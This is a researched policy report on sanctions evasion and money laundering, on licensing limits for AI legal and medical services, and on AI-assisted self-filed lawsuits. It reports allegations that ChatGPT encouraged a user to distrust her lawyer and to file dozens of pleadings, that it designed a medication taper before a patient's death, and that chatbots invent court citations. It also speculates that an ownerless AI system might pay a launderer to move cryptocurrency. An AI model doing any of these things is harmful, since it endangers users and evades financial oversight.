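- **May 2025.** FinCEN proposed cutting Huione off from American banks. The messaging app Telegram then banned its marketplace, which sent customers to another one, Tudou, in which it had already bought a stake.
- **June 2025.** A company called H-Pay appeared on Cambodia's list of licensed payment firms. By November its signs hung on Huione Pay's former branches.
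- **December 2025.** H-Pay's customers rushed to withdraw their money. A note on its door offered them a "Huione Deferred Payment Plan".
- **April 2026.** Cambodia revoked H-Pay's licence as well.

FinCEN expects the group to try again, so in June 2026 it proposed extending its ban to any "successor entity". This would spare the government from writing a new rule for each new name, but banks would still have to recognise the successor.

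Huione lasted for years because it had licences and branches and the Cambodian government tolerated it. Once the government became less tolerant, the group declined much faster. Customers who could not withdraw their deposits bore part of the cost.

### Iran's front companies

FinCEN identified about $14.7 billion of activity between January 2025 and August 2026 that may have been connected to Iranian "shadow banking", networks of front companies that sell oil and make payments for the government. The busiest route, worth $2.6 billion, ran from banks in mainland China to banks in the United Arab Emirates, according to Newsroom America's *Treasury's FinCEN Flags Nearly $15 Billion in Potential Iranian Shadow Banking* (2026).

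The total comes from banks' suspicious activity reports, so it leaves out whatever the banks failed to notice. It can also include lawful payments, as EconoTimes' *FinCEN Cites $8 Billion in Potentially Suspicious Payment Flows* (2026) notes about a different FinCEN figure.

There is stronger evidence that these networks last. In June 2024 the United States sanctioned 44 companies and four men in one network that had moved billions of dollars (The Iran Primer's *U.S. Sanctions Shadow Banking Network*). Two years later, FinCEN found that the methods were much the same. Iran also needed banks that would take its money. U.S. Treasury's *Iran’s Access to UAE Banks Targeted Under Operation Economic Outcast* accuses the Emirati branches of Banque Misr, an Egyptian bank, of processing suspected billions of dollars in two and a half years. The Treasury proposed cutting those branches off from the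 dollar system, which would probably hurt the bank more than losing its Iranian customers.

### How much criminal money do the authorities catch?

The best-known estimate, published by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime in 2011, is that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009 and that the authorities probably seized around 0.2 percent of the criminal money that passed through the financial system. In 2016 the European police agency Europol found that EU countries froze 2.2 percent of estimated criminal proceeds and confiscated 1.1 percent.

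Both estimates divide the money seized by the money that criminals made. Governments can count seizures reasonably well, although many keep poor records, but nobody can count criminal income. To estimate it, the UN combined earlier studies, some of them old, and noted that its result fell within the range of 2 to 5 percent of world output that the head of the International Monetary Fund had given in a 1998 speech.

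The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but the share of criminal income that governments seize is very likely small. If they seized $3 billion a year, that would be 10 percent only if all the world's criminals earned just $30 billion. The UN estimated cocaine sales alone at about $85 billion.

The Bybit theft supports the same conclusion, because the total stolen is known and less than 4 percent of it was frozen. But it is an extreme case, since the thieves worked for a state and used assets that nobody could freeze at the source.

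A single case can also change the annual figure. In October 2025 the Justice Department asked a court to confiscate about $15 billion of Bitcoin, five times the $3 billion in the example. It linked the Bitcoin to Chen Zhi, the head of Cambodia's Prince Group, which prosecutors accuse of running scam compounds.

### Do the rules achieve anything?

Ronald Pol, a New Zealand researcher, argued in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) that anti-money laundering rules achieve very little. He estimated that they affect less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances and that complying with them costs more than a hundred times what the authorities recover. He blamed a system that grades countries and banks on whether they follow procedures and hardly measures whether crime falls.

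Defenders reply that recovering money is only one purpose of the rules, which also deter crime and help detectives. IRS criminal investigators report that more than four in five of the cases they recommend for prosecution involve a suspect named in a financial firm's report. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because American firms file more than 20 million reports a year, most of them routine notices of large cash transactions, and many suspects would appear in one even if the reports did not help detectives.

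Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday argued in 2018 that nobody collects the data needed to judge the system. This is a problem for Pol too, because a low recovery rate shows that criminals keep most of the money they make, but not how much crime the rules prevented. Pol can fairly answer that the people who impose hundreds of billions of dollars in costs should produce the evidence.

The price of laundering is a more useful guide to how porous controls are, because effective controls should make laundering expensive. Controls did raise the price for Russian importers. A company that could once have paid a supplier with one bank transfer now relies on a network of shell companies and false invoices.

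Drug traffickers seem to move money more easily. American investigators have described Chinese money brokers who charge only 1 or 2 percent. The brokers can charge so little because they serve both traffickers with dollars in America and wealthy Chinese who want dollars there but face their own government's limits on moving money abroad. The broker sells the traffickers' dollars to the wealthy Chinese and takes payment in China, so no money has to cross a border. American financial firms reported $312 billion of suspicious activity potentially connected to these networks between 2020 and 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Money Laundering Networks*.

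Pol's conclusion therefore fits ordinary drug money better than it fits sanctions. Enforcement remains uneven even in the United States, which relies on it most. FinCEN's *Press Releases* include a $1.2 billion penalty against Bank of America for failing to deal with and report serious risks. In December 2026, the FATF and two other international bodies concluded that the United States was falling short (Appel, 2026, *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals*).

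### What a small group would lack

These cases probably make the controls look weaker than they are for everyone else. The public record is skewed because governments publish documents about evaders who moved enough money to be worth pursuing, and nobody publishes a list of people who gave up after a few banks refused them.

The successful evaders also had advantages that AI could supply only in part:

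| What the evaders relied on | Example | Could AI supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled workers | North Korea's remote programmers | Largely, and it already does |
| Paperwork and correspondence | The websites and emails of A7's shell companies | Yes |
| People willing to lend a name or an address | Christina Chapman | No, though it could help to find them |
| A bank or licensed payment firm | Huione Pay | No |
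| A protecting government | Russia's support for A7 | No |
| Enough money to survive a seizure | Garantex | Only by earning it first |

The first two rows matter more than they might seem to. A7 needs staff to deal with banks on behalf of hundreds of companies, and any of them could become an informer. With AI, a handful of people might do the same work, which would make a network cheaper to run and harder to infiltrate. VOA's *U.S. Targets Iranian Network Defrauding U.S. Firms* reports that an Iranian network impersonated American companies to buy restricted goods, and AI makes impersonation easier too.

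Better paperwork does not replace having spare companies and bank accounts. If a bank closes one A7 company's account, the network can send the next payment through another company. A three-person group with one company and one account would have to stop. It could form more companies, but each would need a bank willing to accept it and a human to sign for it.

The strongest reason to think small groups could copy these evaders is that they might not have to build anything. Huione's marketplace and the Chinese brokers sell laundering as a service, so a small group can pay to use a network that someone else protects. This already works for ordinary criminals. However, the launderer may keep the money or give evidence to the police, and a cheated customer can hardly complain to a court. H-Pay's depositors found that they had little protection.

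Renting such a network would also be little help to a group that wants to operate openly. Huione could abandon a name when it became a liability, but the three founders of the health charity need donors, staff and patients to recognise the charity's name. Using a launderer to move their money would not get them a lease or a licence, and they would risk prison to avoid checks that they can lawfully pass.

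An AI system with no human in charge has less to lose, because it can't go to prison and may not need a public reputation. It also has more reason to use a launderer, since no bank would accept it as a customer. If it could earn cryptocurrency, it might find a broker who didn't care who was paying. But the authorities could arrest that human broker, who, like Rosa, could also keep the system's money without fearing a lawsuit.

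## Which services may an AI provide without a licensed professional?

An AI system can do most kinds of work without a licensed professional, because most work needs no licence. Only about a fifth of American workers hold one. Anyone may sell software, translations or market research, even if an AI system produced them. But states reserve much of the work in law, medicine and therapy for individual people who hold a licence. Forming a company rarely helps, since a company usually cannot hold the licence either.

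### What a licence requires

Under occupational licensing, a state reserves an activity for people who have qualified for it. Each licence belongs to a named person, and a board or court can take it away. Anyone who does the reserved work without a licence commits unauthorised practice.

Judge Lewis Kaplan's *Memorandum Opinion Granting Motion to Dismiss and Order* (2026) describes how New York licenses lawyers. Applicants normally need a law degree, or four years split between a law school and a law office. They must also pass three standardised tests, complete a course on New York law and show good character. The state can enforce the rules through civil, criminal and contempt proceedings.

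ChatGPT scored 297 on the Uniform Bar Examination, the main test for new lawyers, according to Nippon Life (2026), an insurer that is suing ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI. New York's pass mark is 266. But ChatGPT has no law degree and no character that a committee could assess, and no American state has admitted it as a lawyer.

A legislature could drop those requirements, but discipline would still be a problem. An AI system would lose nothing comparable to the career a lawyer loses when struck off, and its developer could offer the same model under another name. A state could instead approve a particular version of a model and make the developer liable for the model's mistakes. That would be closer to how governments approve medical devices than to how they license doctors.

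### Information and advice

Most disputes are about whether a service provides information, which anyone may publish, or advice about one person's problem. In 1967 New York's highest court allowed a self-help book on wills and estates that included forms and instructions for completing them. Kaplan explains that only services for particular clients count as practising law in New York.

Software makes this distinction harder to apply. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas banned Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that filled in legal forms from users' answers to questions. Within months, Texas legislators exempted software clearly labelled as no substitute for a lawyer, and an appeals court lifted the ban.

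Unlike a form, a chatbot can study a user's letters and recommend what to do next. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that whether such a product is practising law should depend on what its developer built it to do, not on its accuracy or disclaimers. This test seems better suited to chatbots than the Texas rule, because a disclaimer does little to protect someone who follows a specific recommendation.

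The health charity would face the same problem if one of its AI agents read a patient's test results and told her to halve her dose.

### Is there a right to give advice?

Upsolve, an American non-profit, wants to train volunteers to give free help to people whom debt collectors have sued in New York. Defendants can answer these lawsuits by ticking boxes on a one-page form, and the volunteers would follow a 12-page guide to explain which boxes apply. Upsolve says collectors win 70 to 90 percent of these cases because the defendant never responds.

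New York regards this help as unauthorised practice of law, so Upsolve sued in January 2022, arguing that the First Amendment protects the volunteers' speech. The result depends largely on which test the court applies. A law that restricts speech because of its content rarely survives, since the state must show that nothing less restrictive would work. A content-neutral law must serve an important interest without restricting substantially more speech than necessary.

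The first judge applied the strict test and blocked New York from enforcing its rules against Upsolve. In September 2025 a federal appeals court held that the rules were content neutral because they target the "purpose, focus, and circumstance" of legal advice (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit*, 2026). The Supreme Court refused to review that decision on March 30, 2026.

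By then Kaplan had applied the milder test and dismissed the case. Extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026) show that he relied heavily on the difference between information and advice. He reasoned that Upsolve could put its whole guide online but could not apply it to one person's case, where bad advice is most likely to cause harm. He accepted that New York could require less training, but held that the milder test left that choice to the state.

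He gives little weight to what happens without the volunteers. A defendant who can't understand the guide may not respond, and will then lose. Upsolve has appealed again. According to the Manhattan Institute's *Amicus Brief*, which supports Upsolve, the main question now is whether the state needs evidence that the advice harms anyone.

In *Upsolve v. James*, a summary of another supporting brief, Berry and Greenberg (2026) argue that the rules do depend on content. A volunteer may advise someone on managing a debt but commits a crime by explaining the debt's legal implications. The argument has become stronger since March 2026, when the Supreme Court treated talk therapy as protected speech and ruled 8–1 that Colorado's ban on "conversion therapy" violated the First Amendment.

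Reason's *Does the First Amendment protect the right to practice therapy without a license?* (2026) describes therapist Elizabeth Brokamp's challenge to rules that stopped her from treating out-of-state clients online. She lost against New York but won in a federal trial court in Washington, D.C., where an appeal is pending. The article also gives the best reason to think licensing laws will survive. They apply whatever a therapist tells a client, whereas Colorado banned a particular kind of message.

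A victory for Upsolve would help people who give advice with AI, but it might not help an AI system acting alone. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against the company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

DoNotPay advertised its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's and had hired no lawyers to check it. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. According to the FTC's case summary, the order also bars the company from claiming without evidence that it can replace a professional service. The case concerned deceptive advertising, not licensing, so the order does not stop a company from selling AI-written legal documents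 that it describes honestly.

Nippon Life's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns whether a chatbot may do legal work without a licence. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against the insurer in January 2024, and a year later her lawyer told her that she could not reopen it. Nippon alleges that she showed his correspondence to ChatGPT, which encouraged her distrust of him. She dismissed him and used the chatbot to produce more than 60 court filings. Nippon sued in March 2026. *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT* reports that the insurer sought $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

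OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss Nippon Life's lawsuit, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026). The case was still pending in October, according to *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026). Kalish points out that a human friend who had done the same work for Dela Torre would clearly have broken Illinois law, which lets people represent themselves but does not exempt their unlicensed helpers.

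He also accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT's legal help while denying that ChatGPT can know or intend anything. Those positions are compatible, since a tool can be useful without intending anything. Nippon's better reply is that it sued OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and a company can know and intend things.

Nippon's claim has other weaknesses. It relied on a statute about unlicensed individuals rather than a 1917 Illinois law that specifically bars corporations from providing legal services. Nippon was also Dela Torre's opponent, and licensing laws exist mainly to protect clients and courts rather than opposing parties. If Nippon won anyway, developers could face claims from anyone who had to pay lawyers to answer a chatbot's filings.

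A medical case may fit the purpose of licensing better, because this time the person allegedly harmed was the one who received the advice. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in October 2026 after her death. They allege that ChatGPT effectively practised medicine by designing a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medication.

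### Law firms built around AI

Some jurisdictions have made it easier for technology companies to sell legal services. Utah's Supreme Court opened a regulatory sandbox in 2020 in which approved businesses can have non-lawyer owners or use software and non-lawyers to provide some services. Arizona abolished its ban on non-lawyers owning law firms in 2021. A software company can therefore own a law firm there, but the firm needs a compliance lawyer, and its software can't do the work that Arizona reserves for lawyers.

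England reserves less legal work for licensed professionals than American states do. Anyone in England may give ordinary legal advice, but only authorised people and firms may conduct litigation for others. Garfield, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small debts, therefore needed authorisation, which the Solicitors Regulation Authority granted in 2025. Its AI can draft letters and court documents for claims of up to £10,000, but it needs the client's approval for each step and may not suggest case law, where chatbots often invent precedents. Named solicitors remain accountable for everything it produces.

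### AI prescriptions in Utah

Utah has gone further in medicine. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to relax a rule for one company for a limited time, but only if the agency that enforces the rule consents, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

The state signed an agreement with the health company Doctronic in October 2025. Doctronic's AI can renew prescriptions for common long-term medicines for 30, 60 or 90 days. It asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and must refer complicated cases to a doctor. It may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or handle controlled substances. A renewal costs $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

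Doctors check the AI's work in three phases. In the first, which covers 250 renewals in each class of drug, a doctor must approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, doctors review renewals soon after the prescription. In the third, they check a random sample of about 10 percent.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), because the pilot was still in its first phase and doctors were approving every renewal. The board only advises the division, so it could not force a suspension. Limiting the board to an advisory role reduces the risk of doctors blocking a competitor, but it also let officials overrule most of the state's medical advisers.

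In October 2026 Utah allowed Nolla Health's AI to write initial prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports a starting price of $4.99 a month. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

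These numbers are large enough to reveal common mistakes but not rare ones. If an AI system makes a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 cases, there is about a 61 percent chance that its first 500 cases will contain none. If it then handles 10,000 cases and doctors check a tenth of them, they would expect to see only one of the ten dangerous mistakes. The state therefore also needs reports from patients and pharmacists. Doctronic must pass on any complaint or bad outcome it learns about.

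Doctronic's application cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's 99.2 percent of the time. That is encouraging, but the company's founders helped write the study, and it did not test renewals.

### A name on the prescription

A human is still expected to be the "named prescriber" under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite the word "draft" in its title. The licensing division will not punish that person merely for relying on the AI, but this protection applies only if they have no direct contact with the patient.

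The named prescriber thus resembles an openly declared nominee. In the later phases, the prescriber might never see most of the prescriptions issued in their name, and the state has promised not to take away their licence for that. Accountability moves to the company, which patients can still sue. The clause preserving lawsuits in the office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla mentions only people who are "physically harmed", while the clause in Doctronic's agreement covers harm of any kind.

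Utah cannot waive federal law, which requires a prescription from a licensed practitioner. That may be one reason the state kept a human's name on prescriptions. A bill introduced in Congress in 2025 would count an AI as a practitioner if a state authorised the AI and the Food and Drug Administration approved it.

### Bans on AI therapy

In August 2025, Illinois forbade anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists can use AI for administrative work, but not to make therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. Tennessee's narrower law prohibits companies from presenting an AI system as a qualified mental health professional. Utah, by contrast, made an agreement with ElizaChat for a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for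 Prescription Refill Process*.

A Tennessee company can comply mainly by changing its advertising, while an Illinois company would have to change its service. But Illinois exempts self-help materials and peer support, and many people confide in general-purpose chatbots that aren't sold as therapy. Illinois can most easily enforce its ban against companies that openly offer mental health care, which may also be the companies most likely to have hired clinicians to test their products.

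### How many cases can one person review?

Outside these pilots, AI usually does most of the work and a licensed human reviews and signs it. This suits small groups well. The health charity could employ one doctor instead of ten, if the doctor really checked the answers.

The number of renewals a doctor can cover depends on how much checking the rules require. A doctor who spends three minutes on each renewal can review 160 in an eight-hour day. If she has to check only a 10 percent sample, she can cover 1,600.

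Professionals have signed far more than they could read, even without modern AI. In 2014 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau alleged that one lawyer at a Georgia firm had signed more than 130,000 debt-collection lawsuits in about two years. That is roughly 260 every working day, or less than two minutes each. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the system sped up routine payments.

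Giving reviewers more time may not be enough, because people tend to trust a computer's suggestion. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced radiologists were right 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 percent when it was wrong. The least experienced went from 80 percent to 20 percent. The researchers made some suggestions wrong on purpose, so the experiment measured how reviewers respond to errors, not how often AI makes them.

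Regulators can limit a reviewer's workload. Federal rules let a laboratory worker examine at most 100 cervical smear slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which allows nearly five minutes per slide. The limit followed reports in the 1980s that laboratories were rushing the work and missing cancers. Similar limits on people who review AI output would make their signatures more meaningful, but would also bring back much of the labour cost that AI removes. Another option is to insert known errors into the material under review and count how many the reviewer catches.

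### Does licensing protect customers?

The case for licensing is that customers often can't judge a professional's work until it is too late. A patient may not know that a dose is dangerous, and a good review from someone with a different illness is little help to her. Licensing requires professionals to meet a minimum standard before they practise.

There is evidence that licensing can save lives. Mark Anderson and colleagues (2020) studied American midwives between 1900 and 1940, when states introduced licensing at different times, and found that requiring a licence reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7 percent. Many midwives had no formal training before those laws, so even basic requirements could make a large difference.

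The case against licensing is that it restricts competition. Berry and Greenberg argue that established lawyers promoted the limits on unauthorised practice to keep out competitors. Kalish's history partly supports this. In the 1840s and 1850s, New Hampshire and Indiana let almost any citizen practise law, and lawyers later faced competition from corporations doing legal work. But Illinois cited the danger of incompetent representatives as early as 1841, so protecting clients was not just a later excuse.

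Morris Kleiner and colleagues (2016) studied a restriction closer to the one Utah is relaxing. Some states let nurse practitioners prescribe independently, while others required a doctor's involvement. The stricter rules raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3 to 16 percent. The researchers found no sign that the rules lowered infant mortality or malpractice premiums, but those measures could miss smaller differences in quality.

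The two studies are compatible because the first examined the introduction of minimum standards, while the second examined extra restrictions on people who already had substantial training. An AI system doesn't quite match either case. It may have far more medical knowledge than an untrained midwife, but it can't examine a patient, and one faulty update can affect every patient at once. Utah's comparisons between AI and doctors should help show which tasks need a doctor's approval, but a few hundred acne prescriptions will provide little evidence about riskier treatments.

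## Can small groups use AI to gain power through the courts?

Licensing rules limit who may give legal advice, but they do not stop people from using AI to argue their own cases. In the year to September 2025, about 41,000 federal civil cases involved someone without a lawyer, up from an average of about 23,000 a year before chatbots became common. These litigants have not become more likely to win. Suing can still give a small group some power, because a defendant has to spend money defending against even a weak case.

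### What it takes to sue

The plaintiff must be a legal person, which is why Heinecke could not appeal in his steamboat's name. In federal court, the plaintiff must also establish standing by showing a real injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy.

If a web host wrongly deletes the health charity's records, the charity has standing to sue, because it has lost something and the host could pay for it. But it could not sue a drug company over high prices just because it campaigns against them. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge by doctors' groups to the rules on an abortion pill, and held that an organisation cannot "spend its way into standing". AI can help the charity write a complaint, but the charity would still have no injury of its own, so to challenge the prices it would need to find a patient who had paid them and was willing to sue.

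The complaint must allege enough facts to make the claim plausible. The plaintiff also has to pay a filing fee, which is $405 in federal court, about double the median in state courts, according to *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026). The plaintiff must then deliver the papers to the defendant. In the Ooki DAO case, this required using a help chat box.

### Companies need a lawyer

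A law dating from 1789 lets people argue their own cases in federal court, but it does not cover organisations. In the leading case, *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993), a council of prisoners sued over the end of free tobacco and asked the court to waive the fee. The U.S. Supreme Court held that only human beings can get that waiver, relying partly on the long-standing rule that companies and other artificial entities can appear in court only through a licensed lawyer.

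Even a president who is also the main shareholder cannot represent a company in federal court, according to an order from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. Courts have also generally refused to let owners avoid this rule by transferring the company's claim to themselves. Some states are less strict about small claims, and Wisconsin lets a non-lawyer appear for a company in those cases.

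A group that incorporates therefore gains limited liability but loses the right to represent itself in court without a lawyer. AI could prepare the health charity's defence, but the founders would still have to hire a lawyer to present it or risk losing by default. A person who uses Meow to set up a dozen LLCs has the same problem with each one.

An AI-run company would need a human lawyer for every federal case. The departing founder in Bayern's scenario could arrange for a lawyer to defend the company. Bringing a claim is harder, because somebody has to decide what to demand and when to settle, and a cautious lawyer might refuse to take these instructions from software. Delaware's draft avoids this problem by letting only an AIC's owner sue to enforce the company's rights.

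### The surge in self-filed cases

Shah and Levy studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoner cases and organised mass litigation. About 11 percent involved a self-represented party in a typical year between 2005 and 2022. By 2025 the share had risen to 16.8 percent. Self-represented plaintiffs brought almost all the extra cases, which were concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where writing the complaint is much of the work. Patent cases hardly changed.

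The timing suggests that AI is responsible but does not prove it. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts points out that consumer debt and defaults have also risen. Self-filed federal cases increased by nearly 13 percent between 2007 and 2013, a period that included the Great Recession.

The recent increase is much larger. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) found that self-filed cases grew by 86 percent in three years across 89 federal districts. The paper used prisoners' petitions in the same districts as a comparison, since a change in how a court works should affect both groups. By 2025, the self-represented share of non-prisoner cases had risen by 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' cases, or 5.7 points after adjusting for earlier trends.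 The comparison makes a change in court procedure an unlikely explanation. It is weaker evidence against economic causes, because rising consumer debt mostly affects people outside prison.

Shah and Levy also looked for AI-written text in the complaints themselves, running a detector on 1,600 of them, including some written by lawyers. It flagged one of the 800 filed between 2019 and 2022, and 18 percent of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* calls such tools "a limited signal".

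Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* supports that caution, reporting that one detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 percent of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The Stanford researchers calibrated their detectors using filings known to contain AI errors, then found signs of AI in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, California. That figure leaves out debt-collection cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026).

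### Does AI help people win?

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, scored 12,842 complaints filed by people without lawyers for features typical of AI writing, such as sentences of similar length. The complaints that looked AI-written cited more legal authorities, but among recent cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61.1 percent of those with AI-like complaints, compared with 53.6 percent of the others. Plaintiffs won three of the 47 AI-like cases that reached a clear judgment, which is too few cases to show whether AI changed their chances.

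These results don't show that AI damages a good case. People with weak claims may rely on it more, perhaps because no lawyer would take their cases. The scoring also works best on text pasted in with little editing, so careful users of AI may be in the comparison group.

Shah and Levy compared all self-filed cases that ended within 180 days, whether or not they involved AI. Outright wins stayed below 1 percent. The share of cases that settled rose slightly, from about 20 to 23 percent, but the number of settlements more than doubled, from roughly 390 to over 900 a quarter. The terms are unknown, and some of these plaintiffs may have received very little. But if AI caused much of the increase in filings, it has probably helped hundreds more people settle each quarter without improving any one person's odds.

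### Invented cases

Chatbots sometimes invent court decisions that support the user's argument. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a database of rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. It contained 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third, which Charlotin attributes mostly to better AI. He doesn't consider invented citations a major problem, but his database can't include the ones nobody noticed.

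Lawyers make this mistake too. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 885 American entries involving self-represented people and 587 involving lawyers in October. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), lists 100 suspected or confirmed cases in Britain.

Penalties vary widely. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early case, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023. Vaquill puts the median amount in American cases involving lawyers at $3,000 and the largest at $110,204, though these figures include orders to pay the other side's costs. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months. A self-represented person has no law licence, so judges have to rely on warnings, costs and dismissal.

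A lawyer who submits a fake citation does not always lose the case. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a course, but still granted part of his motion.

### A tenant in California and a plaintiff in Maine

Lynn White, a tenant in a California trailer park, is one of the clearest examples of someone winning in court with AI's help. NBC News reported in 2025 that she lost an eviction case after falling behind on her rent, then used ChatGPT and Perplexity, another AI tool, to find errors in the judge's decisions and write her appeal. She got the eviction overturned and avoided about $55,000 in penalties and more than $18,000 in overdue rent. Nobody can know whether she would have won without AI, but she could not afford a lawyer for the appeal.

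A self-represented plaintiff in Maine did much worse after citing two invented cases. In *Scott v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2023), listed in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the court dismissed the complaint and ordered the plaintiff to pay the other side's legal fees and costs. The complaint might have failed anyway, but many chatbot users probably don't expect to risk paying the other side's lawyers.

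They may not expect the other side to read their chats either. A New York federal court has ruled that conversations with chatbots are not privileged, according to i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026). If someone tells a chatbot about the weak points in their case, their opponent could therefore obtain the conversation and use it against them, unless another rule protects material prepared for a lawsuit.

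### How a losing case can still work

If a company would have to spend $15,000 on lawyers to get a weak claim dismissed, it would save money by paying the plaintiff $5,000 to drop it. AI strengthens the plaintiff's position by making it cheap to threaten a lawsuit. Dela Torre's ChatGPT filings led Nippon Life to sue OpenAI, and *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (National Mortgage News, 2026) describes similar complaints from mortgage companies. However, a company that expects many such claims has a reason to fight, because paying one plaintiff may encourage others.

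AI has also increased the work in each case. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, which include filings, orders and hearings, over a case's first 180 days. The average number of entries in self-filed cases rose from 16.9 before AI to 23.3 in mid-2025. In cases with lawyers on both sides, it rose from 18.2 to 22.5, so the opponents of self-represented plaintiffs are probably using AI as well.

Discovery, the stage at which each side can demand documents from the other, gives a small plaintiff more leverage. One person may have a few dozen relevant emails, while a company may have to search millions. But a case usually has to survive the first attempts to dismiss it before it reaches discovery. Cohen-Sasson found that nearly half of the AI-like cases ended before the defendant had answered.

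A small group can gain more by using a lawsuit to delay an opponent than by winning money. A residents' group called Save Berkeley's Neighborhoods persuaded a judge to freeze student numbers at the University of California, Berkeley, because the university had not properly studied the environmental effects of growth. When the state's highest court left the freeze in place in March 2022, the university expected to lose about 3,000 places. Legislators changed the law 11 days later. The group had lawyers and did not depend on AI, but its case shows that a small plaintiff can have considerable power under the right statute until the legislature changes it, which can happen quickly.

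Large numbers of small claims can also put pressure on a company. DoorDash, a food delivery firm, required its couriers to take disputes to private arbitration and agreed to pay most of the fees. After thousands of couriers filed claims at once, a federal judge ordered the company in 2020 to arbitrate with 5,010 of them, at a cost of about $9.5 million in fees before any claim was decided. Arbitration firms have since reduced their upfront fees for mass claims.

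AI could write claims for 5,010 couriers in an afternoon, but a group without lawyers would still have to recruit the couriers. If it then prepared their individual claims, it could face accusations of unauthorised practice of law.

Objections can work in a similar way. Members of a class action can object to its settlement and then appeal, which delays payment to the whole class. Some objectors used to take money to drop their objections. Since 2018, federal rules have required a judge to approve any such payment, which removes much of the reward for objecting in bad faith.

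### How courts respond

Courts have tried several responses to AI-written filings:

- **Disclosure and checking.** Shah and Levy say that most federal district courts now require lawyers to certify whether they used AI. Vaquill stresses that the rules differ between courts, and that the Fifth Circuit considered such a requirement and declined to adopt it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* describes a court rule that instead requires filings to verify that the cited authorities exist. That seems more useful, since a false citation does the same damage whoever wrote it.
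- **Orders against vexatious litigants.** A California court can restrict someone who has lost at least five self-filed cases in seven years, so that they need a judge's permission to file another. This does little about the current surge. Cohen-Sasson found that 79.4 percent of the AI-like complaints came from people who had not appeared in the sample before. A group could also spread its cases among its members, provided each of them had standing.
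- **Fees.** Raising the $405 fee would discourage some weak cases, but also some people with good claims who earn slightly too much for a waiver. Federal judges must dismiss frivolous cases from people with waivers, often before the defendant has to respond. That screening now covers a smaller share of cases, because the proportion of self-represented plaintiffs with waivers fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent.

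Courts are also starting to use AI. Los Angeles Superior Court is working with Stanford researchers on tools that check the documents in debt-collection cases. Pew's *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026) reports that in preliminary tests, people using the AI made 53 percent fewer errors and took 33 percent less time. The court and the researchers will also test AI checks for errors in eviction cases, according to Stanford University (2026).

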